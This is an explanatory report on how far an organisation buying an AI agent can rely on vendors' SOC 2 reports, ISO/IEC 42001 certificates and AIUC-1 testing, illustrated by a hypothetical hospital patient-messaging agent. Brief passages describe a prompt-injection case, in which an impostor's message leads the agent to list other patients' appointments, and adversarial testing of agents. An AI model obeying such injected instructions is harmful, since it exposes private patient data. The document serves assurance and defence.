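# Relying on vendors' certifications for AI safety and security

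## Vendors, deployers and the documents that pass between them

An organisation that buys an AI system from another company usually receives documents with it, such as an auditor's report on the seller's security, a certificate against an international standard, and sometimes the seller's own statement about safety. The buyer then decides whether these documents justify connecting the system to real customers and data. How much they can justify depends on what the auditor, certifier or seller examined and which parts of the product they left out.

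A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system from an outside supplier in its own work or products. The vendor is the company that sells it the system or service. An assurance provider is an outside firm that examines a company for a fee and reports on it. Much of what assurance providers examine is controls, which are rules, processes or technical measures meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. For example, a control might be a rule that departing employees lose their passwords the same day.

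A hypothetical hospital group wants to buy an AI agent (software that takes actions as well as writing text) to handle the messages patients send through its website. The agent would read each message, draft a reply, move appointments and pass anything urgent to a nurse. The vendor has sixty employees. Its agent calls a language model that belongs to a second company and runs on servers rented from a third, a cloud provider. Patients' messages would pass through all three companies, but the hospital group would have a contract only with the vendor. Before the contract is signed, the vendor sends a SOC 2 report (an accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and related matters), a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for how an organisation manages AI) and two pages headed "Our approach to AI safety". The hospital group's compliance officer has a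 week to decide how much to rely on these documents.

The group in this example is invented, but supply chains like its own are common. Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Tennessee, runs a patient-portal assistant on an OpenAI model, which it accesses through Microsoft's Azure cloud. HIT Consultant reported that Oracle, which sells software to hospitals, had built a patient portal on OpenAI's models and planned to release it in 2026.

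### The kinds of document

Accountants and standards bodies use the word "attestation" differently. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard glossary, uses it for any statement that a thing has been shown to meet its requirements, whoever makes the statement. Accountants use it only for an independent accountant's signed opinion on whether a company's statement about itself is fair. In a SOC 2 report, which follows the accountants' sense, the vendor's managers describe their system and assert in writing that its controls work, and the accountant tests the controls and gives an opinion.

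A certification is a statement by a certification body that a company or product meets a published standard. It typically gives the reader far less to read than an attestation does. A certificate may be a page long, whereas the SOC 2 report of OneTrust (2025), a seller of privacy and compliance software, has nearly forty pages of tests and results.

Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body that oversees certifiers, that a certifier is competent and impartial. In the UK, that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, though many certifiers seek it, according to *What is certification?* (2021) from IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, which closed in January 2026. A genuine certificate can therefore come from a certifier that nobody oversees. Hospital staff have an extra reason to be careful with the word, because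 in American healthcare "accreditation" usually means approval of the hospital itself.

The two pages on AI safety are a self-declaration, a statement the vendor makes about itself. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an outside consultant still counts as the vendor's own if the vendor controls the consultant. Checks made by the hospital group, or by someone it hired, would be "second-party" work, and the glossary has no special name for the resulting statement.

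That leaves technical evaluation, in which someone measures what the AI system does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It separates evaluation from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. An evaluation doesn't have to end in a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed.

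| Document | Who issues it | Who usually pays | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation report, such as SOC 2 | An independent accounting firm | The vendor | Customers, likely customers and a few others, often under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The vendor | Usually anyone; the auditor's detailed findings tend to stay private |
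| Accreditation | An accreditation body, such as UKAS | The certification body | Usually anyone |
| Self-declaration | The vendor | The vendor | Whomever the vendor chooses |
| Technical evaluation | A government institute, a specialist firm, the vendor or the deployer | Varies | Depends on the terms between tester and developer |

The vendor pays for most of the documents that reach the compliance officer, which puts the examiner in the awkward position of working for the company it examines. There are also limits on who can read the documents or rely on them. Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, requires a non-disclosure agreement from anyone who wants its SOC 2 report and publishes a summary called a SOC 3 for everybody else, as AWS's *SOC* page explains. Schellman, the firm that examined OneTrust, goes further by naming the intended readers in its report (customers, prospective customers,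 business partners and regulators). It expects them to understand internal control and its limits, and how the supplier's controls fit with those of its own suppliers. Anybody else reads at their own risk and "may not rely on this report". The hospital group would qualify as a prospective customer if someone there could understand the report, but its patients would not qualify.

### What "reasonable assurance" means

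In a SOC 2 report, auditors offer "reasonable assurance", which CAQ (2022), the American audit profession's Center for Audit Quality, describes as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". An accountant reaches it through an examination, the most demanding of the attestation services. A review gives only limited assurance. In a letter on proposed changes to the American standards, GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, argued that a review should involve little more than asking questions and analysing figures, and that readers who need more should get an examination. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the findings but gives no opinion. CAQ notes that the parties to a contract may write "audit" in it and then agree that this last service is enough. A vendor's claim to be "independently audited" could therefore refer to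 quite different amounts of work.

Even an examination gives less assurance than a quick reading suggests, because the phrase "reasonable assurance" applies twice. Schellman sought reasonable assurance that OneTrust's controls were good enough to give *reasonable assurance* that OneTrust kept its commitments to customers. Reasonable assurance means a high level of assurance, but the profession puts no percentage on "high". If it meant 95 per cent at each step, the chance that the auditor is right about the controls and that the controls then do their job would be about 90 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, but the combined assurance is lower than the assurance at either step.

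Schellman also warns that people make mistakes and bypass controls, and that a conclusion about one period may not hold in the next. Its opinion on OneTrust covers the twelve months to 30 September 2025. This is a serious limit for an AI product, because if the hospital group's vendor switches to a new model in October, an opinion on the year to September describes the product before the change. Brundage and colleagues think that findings about AI systems can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. ISO/IEC's glossary also notes that a statement of conformity carries no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, so if the hospital group wants a remedy when something fails, it has to get one into the contract.

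### Processes, security and behaviour

The compliance officer also has to work out whether each document covers the vendor's processes, the product's security or the AI system's behaviour, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Process questions concern how the vendor runs itself, including who decides that a new version of the agent may go live, what they must review first, and what happens to complaints. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mostly covers process. Security questions concern whether the wrong people can get at the messages, such as a criminal, another customer of the same vendor, or a former engineer. Most of the SOC 2 report is about security.

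Behaviour is what the agent does with a message. If a patient writes on Sunday evening that her chest has felt tight since Friday and asks to move Tuesday's appointment, a good agent alerts a nurse instead of just offering her a later appointment.

The vendor could have good governance or good security and still fail this patient. Its review committee could meet on schedule, keep careful minutes and approve a model that misses the chest pain, because nobody had put such a case in the tests. Its engineers could encrypt every message, and the agent could still give bad advice. Conversely, a start-up with an excellent agent may keep no records and leave its database open to the internet.

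For agents, security and behaviour partly overlap. Someone posing as a patient could send the agent a message with instructions to list everyone who has an appointment that day. If the agent complies, it leaks private data even though every password and firewall worked as designed. An examiner who checked only the passwords and firewalls would have missed this weakness.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), lists governance, data security and quality monitoring as separate elements. Under quality monitoring, it advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use and whether they would validate it on a sample that resembles the place where it will run. It also warns that AI tools may not get consistent external review. In 2026 the Joint Commission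 launched a certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, but 24x7 Magazine reported that the certification does not validate or certify individual AI products. A hospital group that earned it would have good evidence about its own committees and monitoring, but very little about an AI agent it had bought.

Accountants make a similar distinction. In *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, expects examinations of how an AI system functions to happen mostly at the companies that develop it, while work at deployers may focus more on governance. The test most useful to the hospital group would therefore take place two companies away from it. Quite possibly, none of the compliance officer's three documents required anyone outside the vendor to send the agent a test message.

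### Why deployers rely on documents anyway

Even so, the hospital group can't check everything itself, and the case for relying on someone else's examination is strong.

A single shared examination of a vendor's security can be more thorough than separate examinations by each customer and still take far less work. For example, a vendor might have sixty employees and a thousand customers, and a decent examination might take twenty days of an examiner's time and ten days of the vendor's staff time. If every customer did its own, the total would be 30,000 working days, and the vendor's share would keep about 45 of its employees busy all year answering the same questions. If one firm instead did a single examination five times as thorough, taking 150 days, and each customer spent a day reading the result, the total would be 1,150 days, about a twenty-sixth as much.

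The numbers are invented, but the real ones can be larger. OneTrust claims more than 14,000 customers. One set of AWS reports from 2026, by the auditor Ernst & Young, covered 188 services over twelve months, and AWS gives its customers the same reports. It also offers them an assessment under a scheme from the data company S&P Global, which AWS says can reduce their work in vetting suppliers.

Deployers rely on vendors' certifications partly to save money and partly because they may lack the skills to test AI systems themselves. A hospital group, for example, employs nurses and network engineers but probably nobody who knows how to attack a language model. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes outside providers as a source of such skills for firms that lack them. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that credible shared audits would let buyers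 decide whether to adopt AI without being among the few that are technically sophisticated. They add that without such audits, a careless developer can make claims similar to a careful developer's while spending less.

AI developers also rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, according to the Journal of Accountancy article, and the hospital group has no contract with the model company anyway. Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Letting a thousand customers' inspectors into a vendor's systems would create a security problem, and some of those customers may compete with the vendor. An auditor bound to confidentiality can examine records that customers would not see and report a conclusion without the details. It is less clear how often this works for AI, since assurance providers told the UK government that they too have trouble getting information about the systems they assess.

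Without the documents, the hospital group would probably email the vendor a questionnaire rather than send its own team to the cloud provider's data centre. The vendor would fill it in about itself, which makes it a self-declaration in the customer's format. Having an accountant ask to see the evidence is a real improvement on that. According to an older article in the Journal of Accountancy, the purposes of SOC 2 from early on included better oversight of suppliers, a widely accepted format for the suppliers and more work for accountants.

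The saving depends on two conditions, though. One is that customers read the report. In the invented example, their reading takes 1,000 of the 1,150 days, so it is the obvious step to skip, but a customer who skips it gets little from having the report.

The other condition is that the customers have the same question. Schellman says that OneTrust's description of its system serves the common needs of a broad range of readers and may leave out things that matter to one of them. This hardly matters for the locks on a data centre, because every customer wants the same locks. Assessments of an AI system's behaviour are harder to share. Vanderbilt Health's assistant, for example, combines each patient's question with the hospital's own triage protocols and routing instructions, so its replies depend partly on material that no other customer has. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits of model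 developers need to go together with assessments where the system is in use. Their proposal leaves out companies that build on someone else's model without extending it much, which may well include the hospital group's vendor. There are no other customers to split the cost of checking whether the agent picks out the chest pain in a message about Tuesday's appointment, and whether the alert reaches a nurse who is on duty that Sunday, because both questions are largely specific to this one hospital group.

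## What a SOC 2 report says about an AI vendor

The SOC 2 report is probably the longest of the compliance officer's three documents, and the vendor wrote a good part of it. An outside accountant signs the opinion, but the vendor's managers decide which product the accountant examines, what they promise about it and which controls they show. The accountant judges those controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria.

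### How an examination works

The managers begin by describing what the system does, who and what runs it, and where its boundaries are. The AICPA has separate criteria for this description. Two companies that published their reports online, the IT services firm ANS (2025) and the travel firm ATPI (2025), both used the 2018 version. If the hospital group's vendor also sells an older appointment-booking tool, and its managers described only that tool, the accountant's opinion doesn't cover the agent. The compliance officer can check this in a few minutes by looking for the agent in the description.

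The managers also set the objectives. Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". According to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), the objectives in a SOC 2 examination are the vendor's commitments to its customers and the requirements that the system must meet. Commitments usually appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. Some requirements come from laws, though accountants don't generally use these criteria to report on legal compliance. If a vendor has promised its customers strong encryption but nothing about the quality of the agent's replies, the accountant has very little to examine about the replies.

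Then the managers choose their controls. One criterion, for example, requires a vendor to remove people's credentials once they no longer have permission to use the system. One vendor might have software that closes an employee's account within an hour of a resignation taking effect, while another might rely on an email from the personnel department and allow two working days. The AICPA sets no deadline, so an accountant could accept both.

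The accountant can test whether a company closes departing employees' accounts in several ways. She can ask the personnel manager whether the control works, watch someone close an account, read the records of past closures, or compare the list of leavers with the list of open accounts. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) rates inspecting records and redoing the work on a sample as generally more persuasive than asking or watching, and treats generic descriptions of tests as a warning sign. KPMG, an accounting firm, sells these examinations and wrote the paper partly to argue against cheaper rivals, but its advice is easy to use. A description such as "Inspected evidence that the control operated" is too generic to show what the accountant did, unlike "Compared the closure time with the leaving date for each employee sampled".

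The report contains the accountant's opinion, the managers' written assertion, their description of the system and, in what KPMG numbers as the fourth section, the tests and results. When a control fails a test, the accountant lists an exception, for example if a departed employee's password kept working for nine days. The accountant then decides whether the vendor still meets the criterion, which it might if a monthly review of accounts caught the mistake. The accounting firm Baker Tilly describes the standard as whether the company's controls "materially" meet the criteria. A report with a clean opinion can therefore list exceptions many pages later, and a reader who stops at the opinion won't see them.

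If the vendor doesn't meet a criterion, the accountant normally qualifies the opinion, approving the rest and naming what failed. Widespread failures lead to an adverse opinion, and an accountant who can't get enough evidence may decline to give any opinion. A qualified opinion isn't always a reason to reject a vendor. The hospital group might reasonably choose a vendor whose opinion was qualified for late reviews of staff accounts over one whose clean opinion covers a different product from the one the group would use.

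### Type 1, Type 2 and the age of the evidence

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's description of its system and on whether the controls would work if followed, as of a single date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, and includes the accountant's tests and their results. A vendor could therefore get a Type 1 report on a password rule it wrote a few days earlier, but a Type 2 report requires evidence of the rule working over time.

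The AICPA's text requires only that a Type 2 report address "a specified period", so a three-month report and a twelve-month report can have similar covers. ANS and ATPI both published Type 2 reports.

Even a yearly report can be out of date. If the accountant takes two months after the period ends to finish and sign the report, and the next report follows a year later, a customer reading the current report is learning about a period that ended between two and fourteen months ago. The earliest tests may concern events 26 months back. Vendors often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed since the period ended. No accountant tests that statement, just as none tests the vendor's two pages on AI safety.

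### The five categories

The AICPA sorts the criteria into five categories, and the vendor chooses how many of them the accountant will cover.

| Category | In every SOC 2 examination? | What it would cover for the hospital group's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Yes, in effect | Whether outsiders or former staff can get at the messages or damage the system |
| Availability | The vendor chooses | Whether the vendor has enough capacity, keeps backups and can restore the service |
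| Processing integrity | The vendor chooses | Whether the system handles each message completely, accurately and on time, as specified |
| Confidentiality | The vendor chooses | Whether the vendor protects restricted information and destroys it when due |
| Privacy | The vendor chooses | Whether the vendor collects, uses, keeps and discloses personal information as it has promised |

Security is in effect compulsory because the AICPA's 33 "common criteria" apply whichever categories the vendor picks, and they are also the complete set of criteria for security. The other categories each add more. Availability adds three, for example, and processing integrity adds five.

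ANS chose only the security category. ATPI chose security and availability for a system that books travel, so its accountant gave no opinion on processing integrity, the category that would cover whether bookings are complete and accurate. That choice isn't improper, and customers presumably notice a wrong flight quickly, but a missed symptom in a patient's message is harder to notice. The hospital group can't tell from "SOC 2" on a vendor's website which categories the accountant covered, so the compliance officer has to look in the report.

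### What 25 clean tests can show

Accountants usually test a sample, and finding no exceptions in it rules out less than many readers would guess. Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every software change, and it made 2,000 changes during the year. The accountant picks 25 at random, finds an approval for each and reports no exceptions. Some of the other 1,975 changes could still have been made without approval.

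Call the true share of unapproved changes *p*. The chance that one randomly chosen change has its approval is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 have it is (1 − *p*)^25. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

If the engineers had skipped approval for about 11 per cent of the changes, or more than 200 of them, the accountant would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of drawing a sample with no missing approvals. That rate is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true rate may well be zero. But at a more moderate rate of 4 per cent, the accountant would find nothing wrong about 36 per cent of the time.

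Larger samples lower the upper limit slowly. The accountant would need 59 clean items to bring it under 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it down to 1 per cent.

The calculation rests on a few assumptions:

- The accountant chose the items at random from the whole year. If the vendor chose them, or if they all came from one quiet month, the formula doesn't apply. (With a random choice, it makes no difference whether the failures were spread out or all happened in one bad week.)
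- The full list of changes was complete. A change that never entered the system can't turn up in the sample.
- The list was much longer than 25. A company with sixty employees might lose eight of them in a year, and the accountant can simply check all eight.
- The accountant recognises a failure on sight. This is easy for a missing approval and hard for an approval that somebody clicked without reading.

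The 11 per cent also applies to a single control, not to the whole report. Several controls usually support each criterion, so an accountant who finds a second one working has some reason to worry less about the first. The figure is still a reason not to read "no exceptions noted" as "no failures".

Auditors often test an automated control just once, reasoning that software that handles one case correctly will handle the next the same way. That works for a rule that rejects short passwords, but it would work badly for the agent, which can reply differently to the same message on different days. Supporting a claim that the agent misses fewer than one urgent message in a hundred would take about 299 suitable test messages with no misses, and the criteria don't require the accountant to send any.

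### What the criteria leave out for an AI product

The current Trust Services Criteria date from 2017. In 2022 the AICPA revised its guidance on applying them but left the criteria unchanged. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned vendors that they might need to change their controls and disclosures because of the revised guidance. Baker Tilly's list of the additions includes ransomware, data-flow diagrams and the recovery of devices from people who no longer need them, but nothing on AI.

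None of the 33 common criteria mentions an AI model, a prompt or training data, but their general wording can cover new products, and a capable accountant could apply much of it to an AI agent. The more important question for a deployer is how much a vendor could leave undone and still meet the criteria.

The processing integrity category comes closest to covering wrong replies. It concerns, among other things, whether systems "perform their intended functions in an unimpaired manner", free from error. However, the vendor may leave this category out of the report, and if it is included, the vendor writes the specifications against which the accountant judges the output. If those specifications call for a draft reply within ten seconds, filed under the right patient, an agent that responds to a message about a tight chest by offering a later appointment would meet them. If the vendor had instead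 promised to alert a nurse to 99 per cent of messages with urgent symptoms, the accountant would have to look at how the vendor keeps that promise. The hospital group can ask for such a commitment in its contract, although a report for all customers may not cover a promise made to one.

The other categories don't fill this gap. The AICPA says that availability does not address a system's functions or usability. The first of the common criteria calls for "a commitment to integrity and ethical values", but it concerns the people who run the company. An accountant could confirm that every employee signed a code of conduct without learning whether the agent gives dangerous advice or treats one group of patients worse than another.

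The criteria are stronger on changes of model. Under criterion CC8.1, a vendor should authorise, test and approve changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures", and a switch from one language model to another fits that wording well. But the vendor decides what counts as a test, so a record showing that it ran twenty sample messages and nothing crashed might satisfy the accountant.

The model company could also update its model without changing the name, in which case the vendor's engineers may have no change to approve. CC9.2 requires vendors to assess and manage the risks from their suppliers, and the guidance under it suggests doing so periodically, but a yearly review could miss a change in the agent's answers for months. The model company's own controls may also lie outside the vendor's examination.

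Manipulation by prompts is harder to match to the SOC 2 criteria. The AICPA defines security to include protection against unauthorised disclosure, so by that definition an agent that lists the day's appointments for an impostor has failed on security. But the criteria that deal with attacks fit this method poorly. CC6.8 covers "unauthorized or malicious software", with antivirus programs among the suggested measures, but the impostor's message contains no software. CC6.6 covers threats from outside the system, with firewalls and extra authentication as example safeguards, but the message arrives through a channel that the hospital group opened for patients.

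CC6.3 is more promising. Under it, a vendor limits access to data by role and considers "least privilege", the principle that nobody should have more access than their job needs. An accountant who treats the agent as a kind of user would ask why it can see other patients' appointments while it talks to one patient, but an accountant who treats it as software might check only the engineers' accounts. Both could sign the same opinion, so the hospital group would have to read the individual tests to find out what the accountant checked.

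### The proposed revision

The AICPA has recognised at least part of the problem. In October 2026 it published an exposure draft of new Trust Services Criteria for public comment. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft has new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). Others cover training data, the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. The draft would also merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add requirements in areas that need more attention.

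These topics match the gaps in the current text fairly well, but points of focus are guidance that managers and accountants may consider when they judge whether a vendor meets a criterion. The AICPA's current text allows managers to adapt or replace points of focus, and it doesn't require accountants to assess whether the vendor addresses each one. Unless the final version changes this, a vendor with no specific defence against prompt manipulation could still receive a clean opinion if the accountant found its other controls sufficient for the criterion.

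Points of focus do have some influence. The 2022 revision was also guidance, and EY still expected that it might lead vendors to change their controls. An accountant who skips prompt manipulation when examining an AI product would find that harder to justify once the AICPA has named it. A customer could also ask the vendor which of the AI points it considered and why it set the others aside. But the hospital group shouldn't assume from a report under the new criteria that anyone tested the agent by attacking it.

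The AICPA is accepting comments on the new criteria until 15 January 2027. The criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed. If that date refers to the start of the period under examination, customers would receive the first compulsory twelve-month reports in early 2029. A deployer that wants the AI points covered sooner could ask its vendor to adopt the new criteria early.

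In November 2026 the AICPA proposed a second change, this time to the criteria for the managers' description of their system, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. This change could matter as much to buyers of AI as the new points of focus. If a hospital group learns from the description which model the agent uses, who supplies it and what patient data it receives, the group can at least work out what to ask next. KPMG's outline of a training session lists the description among the parts of a SOC report that a vendor's use of AI may affect, along with the risk assessment and the skills of the accountant's own team.

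The skills may be the hardest part to supply. An accountant can check for an approval without knowing how a language model works, but judging whether a vendor's defences against prompt manipulation are any good takes someone who knows the attacks. In October 2026 the AICPA joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on a certification for AI systems and agents, separate from SOC 2, which the two organisations call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks involved (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

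## What ISO 42001 certificates and tests of AI systems add

Unlike most of the SOC 2 report, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the compliance officer's folder is about AI, but it covers how the vendor manages AI, not the agent's replies. Two other kinds of evidence relate more directly to the replies: certification under AIUC-1, a newer standard that requires testers to attack the agent, and the safety test results that companies publish for the language models they build. The hospital group's vendor sent neither, but the compliance officer could ask for both.

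### How a company earns an ISO 42001 certificate

ISO 42001 was published in December 2023 and applies to any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which means the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work, not a piece of software.

*What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes the process from the auditor's side. Tamura is a manager at Schellman, the firm that examined OneTrust. A company starts by deciding which AI systems its management system covers and whether it is the provider, producer or user of each. A buyer should check this scope first, because a genuine certificate could cover how a vendor's staff use AI to write code but not the agent the vendor sells to hospitals.

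The company then does an impact assessment, which covers how its AI could harm people or society, and a risk assessment, which covers problems such as bias or a lack of transparency. For the hospital group's agent, the company might record in the impact assessment that a patient with a heart attack could end up waiting for Tuesday's appointment. In the risk assessment, it would consider how that could happen and what would prevent it.

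The vendor then chooses controls from Annex A, a list at the back of the standard, and records its choices in a statement of applicability. For example, it might choose a control on testing before release and write a procedure under which two engineers try the agent on fifty messages. As with SOC 2, much depends on what the vendor decides is enough.

A certification body audits the result in two stages. In stage 1, which typically takes one or two days, auditors read the policies, the assessment methods and the statement of applicability. Four to twelve weeks later they return for stage 2, which takes from three days to nine or more, and check whether the company does what it wrote down. They also look at its internal audits, its management's reviews and its corrections of earlier mistakes. In both stages, according to Tamura, auditors review documents and meet the people responsible. An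 auditor could ask for the results of the fifty messages and the name of the person who approved the release, but isn't required to test the system with new messages.

The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The initial audit covers all the controls in scope, while the surveillance audits are shorter and often cover only a sample. A vendor could change its model several times between audits.

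Tamura writes that certification can signal that a company "prioritizes ethical, trustworthy, and accountable AI governance". That seems about right, though a company can prioritize governance and still do it badly. The certificate has some value for a vendor with sixty employees, which might otherwise never have written down who its product could hurt or who has the authority to stop a release.

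### What ISO/IEC requires of the certifiers

No international standard specifically covered the bodies that issue these certificates until July 2025, when ISO/IEC published *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 42006. It adds AI-specific rules to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. Accreditation bodies can use it when deciding whether a certifier is competent.

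Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. The wording leaves unclear whether that year counts towards the four. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know the client's kind of AI and its line of business, so auditing the hospital group's vendor requires people who understand both language processing and healthcare. The team must also be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed someone back to the part of the management system that failed.

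One year of AI-related work is little preparation for judging whether a company's tests of a language model are any good. An audit team's leader normally needs experience from at least three ISO 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can count instead. A certificate from 2026 may therefore come from a team whose leader was fairly new to AI audits, which is hard to avoid when the standard is three years old.

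The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise an ISO 42001 client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work. It may point out that something could be improved but may not recommend a specific solution.

Before an ISO 42001 audit, the certifier must ask whether the vendor will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the vendor grants access. A vendor can therefore get a valid certificate without showing the certifier its agent's code.

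The other provision requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability on which the certifier relied, so the compliance officer can ask the vendor for that version and see which controls the vendor left out. The certificate must also state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A vendor that puts "ISO 42001 certified AI agent" on its website is therefore claiming more than its certifier gave it. ISO/IEC allows for a separate scheme that certifies AI products and uses the management certificate as one input, but a buyer would need to see the product certificate as well.

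A buyer can also check who accredited the certifier. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own the following May. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists ISO 42001 accreditations from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditation council, RvA.

### ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act

ISO 42001 may help a vendor prepare for the EU AI Act, as vendors that sell in Europe sometimes say, but the certificate doesn't create a legal presumption that a product complies. Article 40 of the Act gives that presumption to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models that conform to harmonised standards. These are European standards written at the European Commission's request and listed by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the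 standard covers.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards for this purpose, and in October 2025 they put a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, out for public enquiry. ISO 42001 had been published nearly two years earlier, so the separate draft suggests that they didn't think the international standard was sufficient. If a vendor claims the presumption, a buyer can ask which standard the vendor means and look for its reference in the Official Journal.

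### What AIUC-1 covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says that ISO 42001 is about how an organisation governs AI as a whole, while AIUC-1 is about whether a particular agent operates responsibly. This distinction is sound, but his conclusion that the two go well together also suits his employer, Schellman, which sells audits under both.

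AIUC attached the standard's full requirements, as released on 15 July 2026, to its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard has 51 requirements in force, in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | An example, applied to the hospital group's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | The agent can open only the records it needs for the patient it is answering |
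| Security | 10 | Testers try to manipulate the agent through the messages they send it |
| Safety | 12 | The vendor lists the harmful things the agent might write, and outsiders test for them |
| Reliability | 4 | Outsiders check whether the agent invents facts or misuses the booking system |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves any change of model |
| Society | 2 | The vendor documents guardrails against use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons |

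Many of these requirements address problems that an accountant could cover only by stretching the SOC 2 criteria. There are separate requirements for prompt manipulation and for leaks of personal data through an agent's replies. Under another, the vendor should define which changes need formal approval, including the choice of model, material changes to the agent's standing instructions, and the addition or removal of guardrails. As an example of a material change, AIUC suggests one that moves performance on the vendor's tests by 10 per cent in either direction.

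Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor should have and others that it may have. In AIUC's example of an agent that handles refunds, the vendor should restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the number or value of its transactions and log every tool call. The vendor may also require a person to approve sensitive actions. An assessor then tries to make the agent issue a refund it shouldn't, and the company that uses the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

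AIUC describes three of its requirements as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, letting users intervene in real time, and ongoing monitoring across categories of risk. This makes sense for an agent that suggests restaurants. But the hospital group mainly needs urgent messages to reach a nurse, and a certificate alone wouldn't show that the vendor had chosen the relevant requirement.

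### How AIUC and its auditors test an agent

External auditors accredited by AIUC examine the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews everything and issues the certificate. BSI, one of the audit firms, describes its part as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls. This resembles an ISO 42001 audit but covers a narrower subject.

According to Sigman, the process starts with the vendor and the examiners deciding which agent to assess. AIUC's staff then look for gaps and work with the vendor to close them, for example by updating policies or changing the software. AIUC tests the agent against realistic attacks and other difficult cases before the auditor evaluates the evidence. Most companies finish in four to eight weeks. AIUC's help with the gaps probably improves the agent, but ISO/IEC forbids ISO 42001 certifiers from giving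 their clients such help because they would later be judging their own advice.

Six of the 51 requirements call for testing by third parties at least every three months:

- resistance to adversarial inputs, such as manipulative prompts
- harmful outputs, which AIUC says include high-risk advice, bias and deception
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope
- other high-risk outputs that the vendor has defined
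- invented facts, usually called hallucinations
- tool calls, including unauthorised actions and access to restricted information

The hospital group's worst case doesn't fit neatly into most of these. If an agent answers a message about a tight chest by offering a later appointment, its reply is polite, accurate and within scope, and the harm comes from the alert it didn't send. AIUC lists healthcare advice as an example of an out-of-scope output, so an agent might pass a test designed for a shop's chatbot by saying nothing about the symptom.

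The requirement on vendor-defined risks could catch the problem. The vendor must list its product's risks and rate their severity, and outside testers must then test for the high-risk outputs on the list. If the list included "fails to alert a nurse to an urgent symptom", the testers would have a reason to send messages about chest pain every quarter; otherwise, they might never send one. The compliance officer can learn a good deal by asking for the list.

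Even hundreds of tests can leave considerable uncertainty about any single risk. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software for auditors, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. KPMG obtained a certificate in August 2026 after more than 900 technical tests. If an agent passed 900 tests without a failure, and all 900 were random draws from one population of messages, its failure rate would be below about 0.33 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for the accountant's sample of 25. But the tests would be spread over several risks. With 150 tests for each of six risks, the upper limit for each risk would be about 2 per cent.

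Attackers also choose their messages deliberately. If a manipulative message works one time in a hundred and an attacker can send a hundred variations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent (assuming the attempts are independent). A low failure rate is therefore more reassuring about honest patients than about determined attackers. To interpret a result, the hospital group would need to know how many attempts the testers made for each attack, whether they adapted after a failed attempt, and what the vendor fixed before the final score.

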